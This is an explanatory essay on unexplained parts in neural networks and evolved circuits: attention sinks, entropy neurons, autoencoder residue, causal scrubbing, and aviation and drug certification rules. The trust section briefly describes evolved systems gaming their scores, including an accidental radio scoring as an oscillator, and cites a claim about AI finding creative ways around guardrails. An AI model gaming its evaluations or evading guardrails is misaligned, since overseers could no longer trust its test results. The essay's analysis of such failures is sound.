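The most informative comparison is between the two gates. A gate with a fixed setting hardly reduces the sinks, while one that responds to the text nearly eliminates them. This is good evidence that sinks adjust each head to the text, and ablation can't supply evidence of this kind. The table also shows that massive activations and sinks can each exist without the other, and that models can lack either one without an increase in perplexity. Both are necessary in an ordinary finished model, but only because training happened to build the rest of the model around them.

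Qiu, Huang and colleagues are less optimistic about removing massive activations. When they replaced normalisation with the same sort of entry-by-entry function, training broke down at most learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), and the one version that worked was clearly worse than the standard model. Much of this disagreement may come from the learning rates used. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard model, while Qiu, Huang and colleagues, whose altered model failed to train even at 0.001, used 0.0043 for theirs. Massive activations may make training at high learning rates possible, which a comparison at low rates wouldn't reveal.

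The two groups agree about the gate. Capping activations at 100 made training break down without a gate, but a cap of 10 did only slight harm with one.

Some released models already use these ideas. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that its sinks are weaker and its largest activation is only 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each head an extra, learned place to put unwanted attention, and its ordinary tokens show neither sinks nor massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues had tried something similar in GPT-2, a small model, where massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the developers tested the GPT-OSS method in their own model, some heads used the new place while others kept using the first token, so they left the method out of the final design.

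Qiu, Huang and colleagues also found what they call residual sinks, which neither design had removed. These are a few positions in the vector that have large values on nearly every token, and they appear in all four large models they examined, including Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS. Normalisation explains them too, by a mechanism that is easiest to see in a group of neurons that researchers had studied earlier.

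### Neurons whose output goes almost unread

Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of several language models, where a neuron's output passes through only the final normalisation and the output layer. Some of these neurons have very large output weights, yet they write in directions that the output layer maps to nearly zero. Training normally penalises large weights, so it was strange that these stayed large. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because changing their activations affects how spread out the model's predictions are, but nobody had shown how they have this effect.

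Suppose, for example, that the final vector has three entries, (4, 3, 0). Normalisation divides it by its length, which is 5, and gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The output layer multiplies the first entry by 10 to get the score for "cold" and the second by 10 to get the score for "warm", and ignores the third. The scores are 8 and 6, which correspond to probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent.

Now an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third entry. The vector becomes (4, 3, 12), and its length rises from 5 to 13. After normalisation, the scores are about 3.1 and 2.3, and the probability of "cold" drops to 68 per cent. "Cold" is still the most likely output. The model is less confident in it, even though the output layer does not use the third entry.

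To test for this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's error. They measured the total effect by letting normalisation respond as usual, and the direct effect by holding its divisor at the original value. In the toy example, removing the neuron's 12 raises "cold" from 68 back to 88 per cent if the divisor can change, but has no effect if it stays at 13. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

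They also found that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely in directions that barely affect the output layer. The model's vector has 768 entries, and there are about a dozen such directions. The same pattern appeared in other models, including LLaMA2-7B. The neurons' role seems to be hedging the model's predictions. When a text repeats an earlier passage, for instance, they lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which reduces the penalty for a wrong guess.

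An entropy neuron therefore resembles Thompson's bottom-right cell, whose output led nowhere. A diagram of direct connections would suggest that either could be removed without loss, but both act through something they share with other parts of their systems. In the network, this is a division written into the program, so anyone can calculate its effect exactly or hold it fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did. Nobody has identified the physical effect that links Thompson's cell to its neighbours.

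According to Qiu, Huang and colleagues, residual sinks work in much the same way, but throughout the network and on a larger scale. A very large entry makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other entries. The model then multiplies the large entry by a tiny weight, such as 0.006 where a typical weight is about 1, so it has little effect on the next block. When the researchers added a small gate after normalisation to do the rescaling explicitly, the largest activation in a test model fell from 2,800 to 430, and the model's error fell slightly.

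### What sparse autoencoders leave over

In each of these cases, researchers started with a part that stood out. With a sparse autoencoder, they try to account for everything at once. This second network rebuilds a model's activation vector by adding together a few entries from a dictionary of many thousands. People can often label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts about a particular city. But the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this difference in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

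Deleting this residue means passing the rebuilt vector on to the next layer in place of the original. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, and the model then performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that deleting the residue does more harm than a random change of the same size. Later work found that this difference disappears if the random change resembles the difference between two real activations, so deleting the residue may be no more harmful than any other realistic change of that size.

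Engels and colleagues found that probably only part of the residue consists of entries the dictionary hasn't learned yet. Using about 247,000 activations from each of several models, they fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the numbers in the original vector, to predict the residue. Such a formula could predict about half of the residue itself and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size, though the exact shares depended on the model, the layer and the autoencoder. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

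The half that the formula couldn't predict seems to differ in kind from the predictable half. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on it, the autoencoders reconstructed it less accurately than the predictable half, and people would find the resulting entries harder to interpret. In the middle layers, it also stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, provided the number of entries in use at once didn't change. If that continues, larger dictionaries will not get rid of it. Each half raises the model's error in proportion to its size, so the unpredictable half isn't harmless noise.

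Some of the residue could arise because the autoencoder picks the wrong entries from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this with a slower, more careful method of choosing entries, which reduced the unpredictable half only very slightly. Predicting that half from the dictionary entries active in earlier parts of the model worked better, but still left much of it unexplained.

Deleting the residue lowers performance, so it is necessary in the sense used here, and nobody knows what most of it contributes. But it isn't a part in the way that a neuron or a logic cell is, because its boundaries depend on the autoencoder. A different autoencoder trained on the same model would leave a different residue.

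## How can an unexplained part be explained or avoided?

To explain a part, investigators form a hypothesis about what it might do, then test it with a change they haven't tried yet. Designers can avoid some unexplained parts by testing candidates under varied conditions, rewarding short designs, or limiting the number of connections. These precautions require more computation, ranging from a few hundred extra rounds of search to a hundredfold or greater increase in computing power.

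### The investigator's methods

In 1999, Thompson and Layzell listed the methods available for analysing a strange evolved circuit and said that some are closer to neuroscience than to engineering.

Investigators learn little about how the circuit works by watching it do its normal job, because any good tone discriminator gives one output for each tone, whatever is inside it. They therefore create abnormal conditions by feeding in odd signals, changing the temperature or supply voltage, disabling parts, or injecting signals at internal points.

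Garvie, Flascher and colleagues (2020), in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, studied an evolved circuit of at most 256 transistors that steered a small robot to a target in a cluttered arena. When they held all its visual inputs at zero, the robot drove in circles with a radius of 12 cm but still avoided the walls, so it was using both its camera and its infrared sensors. The robot also straightened its path whenever one particular light sensor fired. In that arena, the robot's natural curve and the position of three white cylinders were enough to bring it to the target. Someone studying the circuit on a bench, without the cylinders, would have had little chance of working out that sensor's role.

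Observing a system under abnormal conditions can be misleading, because it may do things it never does in normal use. Measuring instruments also disturb the system. A probe adds a small electrical load, and reaching a signal deep inside a chip can require new wiring past the cells under study. Thompson and Layzell found that a probe could stop the tone circuit from working.

Mathematical analysis gives the most general answers, and it may work on a section of a circuit even when the whole is too complex to solve. However, its starting assumptions can exclude relevant behavior. An investigator who treats every cell as a perfect logic gate can prove a good deal about the circuit's logic, but will miss any other physical effects in the silicon.

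Simulation allows thousands of quick trials. If a simulated circuit fails where the real one works, the real one depends on something the model omits, which the investigator must still identify. Even if the outputs match, a simulator with enough adjustable delays may produce the right output for the wrong reason. Rebuilding the circuit from separate components makes every signal easy to measure and tests whether the behavior depends on the original chip. But a copy may also fail because the builder got one delay slightly wrong.

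Garvie and colleagues changed the whole medium and repeated the search for a controller that avoids obstacles. They first bypassed the chip's transistors, so that it could only route signals, and then used a simulated grid of simple threshold switches. Neither setup produced a working controller in ten runs of 12,000 generations each, while all ten runs on the full chip succeeded. A simulated grid whose units responded gradually over time succeeded in five of ten runs. These results are decent evidence that the circuit's internal behaviour over time helps with the task. They don't identify which transistors a finished controller needs, because each medium required a new search.

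An investigator can measure a chip's power use without disturbing its internal wiring. Gates in the most common type of chip draw most of their power when they switch, so a sufficiently fast measurement shows when gates are switching, once the investigator has removed the capacitors that smooth the supply. A radio receiver can also detect rapid switching, though it might pick up interference from nearby equipment, such as a computer. Neither method locates the activity precisely, and both can miss slow changes, such as the gradual movement of charge that Thompson and Layzell suspected in the tone circuit.

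Examining the circuit's ancestors is often more helpful. A mechanism may be easiest to recognise when it first appears, before later mutations refine it. Comparing the first circuit that has the mechanism with its parent can narrow the cause to a few changes. However, later generations may have replaced the mechanism, so the investigator must check that the finished circuit still uses it.

Related designs in the final population provide similar clues. If ten good circuits share one loop but differ everywhere else, the loop deserves attention, although they may share it only because they inherited it. Layzell later investigated why populations of evolved circuits often include one that copes with a missing component. He found that the circuits that coped were surviving descendants of an earlier and quite different design. The tolerance therefore seems more likely to be left over from the population's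 history than to have shaped the best circuit.

Investigators can also create variation on purpose. Julian Miller and colleagues evolved many circuits that add one-bit or two-bit numbers. They compared the circuits and recognised the principle of the ripple adder, in which each stage adds two digits and passes the carry to the next. They hadn't built this principle into the search, but engineers already knew it, which must have made it much easier to spot.

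### How to tell whether an explanation is right

An explanation of a part is better if it correctly predicts the effect of a change that was not used to develop the explanation, because plausible stories about parts are easy to invent.

The grey cells suit such a test. If they matter because they adjust the delays of nearby signals, someone could clamp one and correct the delay another way, perhaps by lengthening the signal's path slightly. Some amount of correction should make the circuit work again. If none does, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or the new path has disturbed something else. Success would be stronger evidence than the similar faults that Thompson and Layzell saw in their simulation, which other disturbances might also cause.

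Predictions can also rule out a rival explanation. If the robot had only learned a fixed route to the target, it should have failed when Garvie and colleagues moved the target or removed part of a barrier, but it still succeeded. It must also have been using something besides its natural curve and the white cylinders, probably a second sensor that helps it detect the target.

Another test is to build a simpler part that does the same job, as Herrmann and Pallez did with their packing rule. When Garvie and colleagues simplified their controllers, the simpler circuits gave them a first idea of how the originals worked, but the robot behaved differently. They took the differences as indirect evidence that the originals also relied on subtle changes over time, which the simplified versions had lost.

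Successfully replacing a part is better evidence of what the part does than of how it does it. For example, the patch that compensated for a deleted super weight revealed little about how the original weight worked.

Some systems may not divide into parts with separate jobs. *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (Sekanina, 2005) concludes that we can't classify evolved systems as computing mechanisms because, in general, we don't understand how or why they compute, even when they meet their specification. Thompson and Layzell were less concerned about this, and proposed replacing the vague demand to "understand" a circuit with specific questions that an engineer needs answered, such as whether its behaviour could change over a long period.

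### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing, a formal version of the prediction test for neural networks. The investigator first states a hypothesis about which parts affect the output and which features of the input each part responds to. If a part responds to only one feature, swapping its value for the one it takes on another input with the same feature should not harm the network's performance. The investigator makes all the swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true and measures how much of the performance remains.

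Suppose a small language model has to close a piece of quoted text with the kind of mark that opened it, single or double. Someone proposes that one neuron records the opening mark and passes this information directly to the output, and that nothing else affects the choice. One step of the test would go like this:

1. Take a text about cats that opens with a double mark.
2. Choose another text at random from those that open with a double mark, perhaps one about taxes, and copy the neuron's value from it.
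3. Choose a third text at random, with either kind of mark, and copy the values of all the other parts from it.
4. Calculate the output from these borrowed values and check whether the model still closes the first text with a double mark.

The investigator repeats this with many texts. If the intact model is right 98 per cent of the time, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the scrubbed model is right 86 per cent of the time, the share of performance that survives is

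(86 − 50) / (98 − 50) = 75 per cent

The missing quarter must come from something the hypothesis leaves out. For example, the neuron might also respond to the length of the text, or a second neuron might carry the same information. Ordinary ablation could have shown that the first neuron was necessary, but not whether it responded only to the opening mark. Because the borrowed values come from real texts, the test also avoids many of the extreme values that setting a neuron to zero can produce.

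A perfect result doesn't prove the hypothesis. The claim that every part responds to every detail of the input allows no swaps, so it always passes, but it explains nothing. Mistakes can also cancel out. A hypothesis that leaves out both the motor and the filter in the imaginary radio might pass, because removing them together does no harm.

### Testing candidates in several places

Many puzzling parts of physical circuits depend on a peculiarity of one chip or one room. If that peculiarity varies during the search, a circuit that relies on it will score badly.

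In 1997 Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips of the same model, chosen from separate batches to make them as different as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the power-supply voltages would vary too. Testing the chips one after another would have lengthened his search from two or three weeks to 20 to 30 weeks, but they could run in parallel, so the main cost would be equipment.

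Thompson then built a controlled environment of this kind, which, according to Whitley and colleagues, he called the Evolvatron. It held five chips at the limits of the conditions in which a circuit would have to work. Thompson started with the final population from the tone experiment and let it evolve further. Some robustness appeared in four out of five cases.

Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, this time letting the search use or ignore a steady 6 MHz clock signal. The evolved circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly, which no simulation had done for the original tone circuit. Its operation could therefore be traced on a logic diagram, although the simulation also showed many brief stray signals that a human designer would probably have avoided. The experiment both varied the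 conditions and provided a clock, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

Garvie and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though with only one chip. They evolved ten controllers on the top half of the chip, and all ten failed when moved to the bottom half. In the example they describe, the robot spun on the spot. They then ran the search ten more times, choosing a half at random for each trial, and all ten controllers worked in both halves. In the runs they describe, evolving a controller took about 300 generations with one half and 500 with both.

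The state in which one test leaves the chip can also affect later scores. Some of the researchers' circuits for recognising spoken words improved with repeated testing, probably because electric charge was building up. These circuits spread through the population until a new variant discharged the chip and all the circuits' scores collapsed. Loading random settings between tests solved the problem. The researchers also tested each word-recognition circuit between 3 and 25 times to get reliable scores from noisy measurements.

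Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory varied the conditions more radically by testing some candidates in each generation on real hardware and others in simulation. This favours designs that work in both, which can't depend on an effect the simulator leaves out.

Varying the tests doesn't always produce a general solution. Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using a fresh random selection of the possible multiplications in each generation. None of the circuits they evolved got every multiplication right. A circuit that works at 20 °C and 40 °C will probably work at 30 °C, but one that gets 3 × 5 and 3 × 7 right may still get 3 × 6 wrong.

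### Rewarding short designs

A simple way to discourage unnecessary parts is to charge for them:

fitness = score − *c* × length

Here *c* is the penalty for each line of code or each component. Even a tiny penalty would favour deleting the ten useless lines in the packing rule c12. It wouldn't remove the strange subtraction in c14, because that line greatly improves the score. A length penalty therefore mostly removes unnecessary parts.

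The penalty can still prevent some unexplained parts from becoming necessary. In the toy program that measures the distance between two numbers, it would probably have removed the line that drops minus signs before the subtraction came to depend on that line. The penalty must be large enough to be detectable above the noise in the scores.

If the penalty for each part is too large, the search discards useful parts. With *c* at 0.1, it removes a line that improves the score by 0.05. One method for designing digital circuits avoids this by scoring only correct outputs until a circuit gets them all right, and then counting its gates. Smaller designs may also handle new inputs better. When Iwata and colleagues favoured small circuits in a search for pattern recognisers, the resulting circuits generalised better.

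However, penalizing length may make the search harder. Vesselin Vassilev and Miller found that evolving a three-bit multiplier became harder when they prohibited mutations that left the score unchanged. Such mutations let a population drift to designs from which it can improve, and a length penalty discourages any of these mutations that add material.

Some searches favour small working cores even without a penalty for size. Thompson noted that searches like his can drift toward designs that most mutations don't harm. Mutations are less likely to damage a circuit with fewer working cells, and he suspected that this might be why his circuit's core was so small.

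### Training networks with few connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied a related idea to language models in 2025. They forced most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part the model didn't need, replacing each with its average value.

One task was closing quoted text in computer code. In the small circuit that remained, the role of each part and the route between them were clear. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished double marks from single ones. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

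On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping sparse models understandable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. A clear explanation of a sparse model doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary model that does the same task, although the team had some early success linking the two.

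### Letting programs do the explaining

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the connections that matter to a task. Their program, ACDC, tries removing each connection in turn and leaves out those whose loss hardly changes the output. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence about a period of years with an end date later than the start date. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and these included all five types of component that researchers had previously identified by hand. The program maps only the connections, so a person still has to work out what the components contribute. Like any search that removes parts in sequence, it can also discard one of two redundant parts.

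Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest roles for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron, and it wrote a short description of what the texts had in common. The researchers then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activity on other texts. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. A high score shows only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

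Eric Michaud and colleagues automated the stricter test of building a simpler replacement. Their 2024 system, MIPS, takes a small network that has learned a task such as adding binary numbers and converts it into a short Python program. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs without access to the networks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Language models have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably solve more.

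## What do safety rules require when nobody can say what a part is for?

The main safety standard for aircraft software requires the maker to remove code that can't be traced to a requirement, even if the program runs well with it. Nobody can apply that rule to the individual weights of a neural network, so aviation regulators propose to check the training data, the training process and the finished network's behaviour instead. Drug regulators are more permissive, and can approve a drug when nobody knows how it works, as long as trials show that it is effective.

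### How aviation traces code to a purpose

The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as evidence that software is fit to fly but doesn't require it, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The standard grades software from A to E by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no objectives to meet.

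At the stricter levels, engineers work down from purpose to code:

1. System requirements state what the aircraft needs from the software.
2. High-level requirements state what the software must do to provide it.
3. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly.
4. Tests check the code against the requirements.

The engineers record the links between these stages in both directions, so they can check that every requirement has code and that all the code has a requirement.

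A low-level requirement that goes beyond anything stated at a higher level is called a derived requirement. For example, the system requirements might call for a monitoring program without saying how often it should repeat its check, so a derived requirement would set the interval. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that engineers must state why each derived requirement exists and pass the requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

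Engineers also record which code the tests never run. NASA's software handbook gives four possible explanations for such code. It may do something essential that nobody wrote a requirement for, or have a requirement but no test. It may be extraneous, meaning it traces to no requirement, or it may be deactivated.

Dead code is a type of extraneous code that got into the program by mistake and can never run. Deactivated code is included on purpose, for example to control a second radio that only some of an airline's aircraft carry.

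| Kind of code | Does it trace to a requirement? | Can it run in service? | What must the maker do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | No | Remove it |
| Other extraneous code | No | Possibly | Remove it |
| Deactivated | Yes | Only in certain configurations, or never | Prevent it from running by accident |

Pothon describes one exception to removal, which lets extraneous code stay in the source code if the maker shows that it is absent from the version the computer runs, and has procedures to keep it out of future releases. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) points out that deactivated code must itself meet the standard. Makers had sometimes checked only the mechanism that keeps it switched off.

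Removing dead code early can keep a program from coming to depend on it. In the toy program that measured the distance between two numbers, the instruction to drop a minus sign never ran at first, and tests at that stage would have exposed it as dead code. One mutation later, the program depended on the instruction, and the same tests would have run it without flagging it.

### One evolved line under these rules

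Suppose an airliner's radio uses the evolved packing rule c14 to fit maintenance messages into blocks of 100 bytes. The requirements are that the rule puts every message into a block with enough room and that it uses at least 3 per cent fewer blocks than BestFit on typical traffic. The software is Level C. The puzzling line subtracts the previous block's score from each block's score.

The tests run this line constantly, so a search for unexecuted code won't find it. But a reviewer who follows the links from the code up to the requirements finds none that calls for the subtraction. The line is extraneous but not dead, because it runs, and it isn't deactivated either.

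The maker could delete it, but the program would then waste too much space to meet the 3 per cent target. The maker could instead write a derived requirement to "subtract the previous block's score". That would formally complete the links, but the requirement would still need a reason. "The program uses more blocks without it" is only the result of an ablation, and a certification authority might not accept that as a reason. The safety assessors would also want to know why swapping two blocks can change where a message goes.

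The best choice is to replace c14 with the simpler rule that Herrmann and Pallez derived from it. That rule avoids leaving gaps too small for most later messages, and an engineer can write down a reason for each of its steps. It also needed slightly fewer bins than c14, so requiring an explanation would not have reduced performance in this case, although somebody had to do the analysis.

Tracing doesn't catch every pointless line. A requirement not to use bins with 8 to 21 units left would cover the ten superfluous lines in c12, so they could pass the review.

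It also doesn't guarantee that the requirements are right. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it relies on a separate process for assessing system safety. Software could satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements were poor. Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard often doesn't explain why meeting a given set of objectives is enough. Confidence in the standard seems to rest partly on experience. Pothon reports that the committee behind the 2011 revision kept the basic principles of the 1992 version because they had proved their value.

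The rules are also looser where a fault would do less harm. At Level D, makers no longer have to supply low-level requirements or source code as evidence, which makes it easier to use ready-made software. If the radio's software were Level D, c14's strange line might never be reviewed.

### Why a network can't meet these rules weight by weight

A neural network runs on a short program that multiplies and adds, and its weights determine the output. Engineers can trace the program to requirements, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret the weights well enough to link each one to a requirement.

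Even a well-studied weight would be hard to justify by pointing to a requirement. Researchers know much of how a super weight acts, but a small patch to other weights could largely make up for its loss, so a requirement could hardly call for that weight to have that value. Removing every weight without a requirement would remove the whole network.

Checking which parts the tests run doesn't help either. In an ordinary program, tests reach a branch for icy weather only if at least one of them involves ice. In a typical network, every input passes through all the neurons, so Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test gives 100 per cent coverage. The network may still never have processed a picture of ice.

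### What regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on what it calls learning assurance. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which runs to 283 pages, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a maker has to do the following, among other things:

- define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the data represent them;
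- keep separate data for training and testing;
- put a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new data;
- test how it responds to noise and unusual inputs;
- record how each version came from its data and training runs;
- show that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer hasn't degraded its behaviour.

These records document a weight's origin but not its role. They let an investigator trace a bad decision to, say, a batch of mislabelled pictures. EASA also expects explanations that suit engineers and pilots, such as a map of the parts of an image that influenced the output. Where nobody can fully explain the network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

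EASA has made only narrow concessions so far. It initially accepts only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in software or hardware at levels A and B. In late 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

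The FAA has started with individual projects. One is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a method that needs much more computation. The network is Level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins supplied a description of the network, its data, its training and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that such a network complies with the existing rules.

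A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, has been working since 2019 on a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard adds a stage for data and training between the requirements for the whole system and the existing standards for software and hardware. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

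Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. They also describe a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. The FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how makers develop a network and too little on the network they install. It wants measurements of the finished network, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Both kinds of evidence are useful, because a careful process can still produce a bad network, and a good test result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test data leaked into training.

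### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

US law requires well-controlled trials showing that a new drug works and evidence that it is safe, but not an explanation of how it works. If nobody knows the mechanism, the manufacturer has to state that on the label.

Levetiracetam, a drug for epilepsy, went on sale this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999 for use alongside other treatment in adults with partial seizures, which start in one area of the brain. The main evidence came from three trials with 904 patients whose existing drugs weren't controlling their seizures. In the American trial, weekly seizures fell by at least half in 7.4 per cent of patients on a placebo, 37.1 per cent of those on 1,000 mg a day and 39.6 per cent of those on 3,000 mg.

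Such a trial resembles an ablation experiment in which the drug is the part. Because patients receive the drug at random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a large difference between them is good evidence that the drug caused it, whatever the mechanism. As with any ablation, the result is limited to the conditions tested, in this case patients who were also taking other epilepsy drugs, and it doesn't reveal what the drug does in the brain.

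Doctors did know, for example, that about two-thirds of each dose leaves the body unchanged in the urine, so people with weak kidneys need less. In 2004 Berkley Lynch and colleagues found that the drug attaches to SV2A, a protein on the tiny sacs from which nerve cells release chemical signals. Brain tissue from mice without the protein didn't bind the drug. This binding is an important part of how the drug works, but the US label still describes the precise mechanism as unknown.

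Monitoring after approval can reveal harms too rare to show up in trials of this size. In November 2023, after levetiracetam had been on sale for 24 years, the FDA warned that it can cause a rare reaction with fever, rash and damage to internal organs. The agency had found 32 serious cases worldwide, and two of the patients had died. It added a warning to the label and left the drug on the market.

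### Where each approach works

The best reason to demand an explanation is that it can cover situations nobody has tested. An engineer who knows why a line of code is there can work out what it will do with an unusual input. This is especially important for aircraft, because every copy of a program has the same faults and a whole fleet could meet the same conditions on the same day. A crew also can't stop a flight halfway across an ocean the way a patient can stop taking a pill that causes a rash.

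Tracing works when people can specify the task in advance and are free to choose how to do it, as with a fuel gauge. They can't fully specify the task of finding a runway in a camera image, because nobody can list all the patterns of light that make up a runway.

Experience in medicine shows that plausible explanations can be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger and the drugs suppressed them. In a trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of the 755 on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos. A rule that accepted a plausible mechanism instead of a trial would have let the deaths continue. But requiring a full mechanism as well as a trial would have kept levetiracetam from people who were having seizures, because nobody fully understood how it worked.

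Trial evidence works best when future cases resemble the tested ones and users can detect harm early and stop it. The aviation software standard DO-178C already accepts some evidence of this kind. It lets a maker cite a program's service history in place of some of the usual evidence, if the program was used in a relevant way and the maker recorded its problems. Pothon notes that the standard sets no fixed number of hours, but a maker who wants more credit needs a longer record.

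Under a medical approach, the airliner's radio could keep c14's strange line. The maker would compare the program with and without the line on real messages, get approval for messages of those sizes, and monitor the results in service. The approval would have to be limited to those sizes because c14 does badly on most other packing problems. If the airline began sending larger messages, the maker would need a new trial.

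## When can a system with unexplained parts be trusted?

People can reasonably trust a system with unexplained parts when other evidence shows that it will rarely fail in the conditions where they will use it. Tests can supply that evidence if an occasional failure is acceptable. If failures must be as rare as in an aircraft's flight controls, the tests would take longer than a human lifetime. Engineers then have to understand at least part of the system, or add a simpler mechanism that catches its errors.

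### The argument for distrust

A system with unexplained parts can pass its tests and fail later. An unexplained part may depend on a condition that will change, and nobody can watch for the change without knowing what the condition is. The part may also have raised the score during the search without helping with the task the score was meant to measure.

A system with unexplained parts may stop working when its surroundings change, or it may score well on a test without doing its intended job well. Some of Bird and Layzell's evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron. Another of their circuits, an accidental radio, earned a good score as an oscillator by amplifying signals from nearby computers. In the AICHILLES study, many of the evolved programs beat human-written ones on a benchmark but did worse on other inputs.

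Dharna and colleagues argue that good and bad surprises come from the same process, which rewards whatever works. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, where players learn never to make that kind of move. Some experts thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. Strange behavior alone is therefore poor evidence of a fault. Still, Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI that finds creative ways around its guardrails.

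Thompson's circuit also comes up in arguments about AI risk. One contributor to a forum on the subject asked whether the others would accept a circuit that fails in a physics simulation, works better in reality than anything humans have designed, and needs mysterious parts that aren't connected to anything. According to one description in the discussion, the circuit stops working if those parts lose power.

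The claim about simulation is correct. The circuit is also much smaller than a conventional design using the same cells would be. But it isn't better than every human design, since an ordinary counter with a clock could tell the tones apart without being disrupted by changes in temperature. Thompson clamped the outputs of the unconnected cells rather than cutting their power, and for most of them the effect was mild.

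The case supports the worry about changing conditions, because the circuit made errors when the room was too hot or too cold and did worse on another chip. But nobody has traced these weaknesses to the unconnected cells, and they may come from part A, whose connections are ordinary. Thompson also found the temperature problem by testing the circuit, without explaining how it worked. The case doesn't support the worry about parts that only raise the score, because the circuit did the task he wanted. The accidental radio is a much better example of that problem.

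### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

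*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has passed every trial, the "rule of three" sets an upper limit on its failure rate of about three divided by the number of trials. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule, which the statistician Hanley set out in 1983, to surgeons. If a new operation has gone well for all of its first 30 patients, the complication rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

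If Thompson's circuit identified 3,000 half-second tones in a row without a mistake, which would take 25 minutes, its error rate would probably be no more than 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate was no more than 1 in a billion would take 3 billion tones, or about 48 years.

The rule applies only to the conditions of the test. Testing a circuit with 3,000 tones on one cool evening doesn't show how reliable it is in other weather. Knowing which conditions to vary is especially hard when a part is unexplained.

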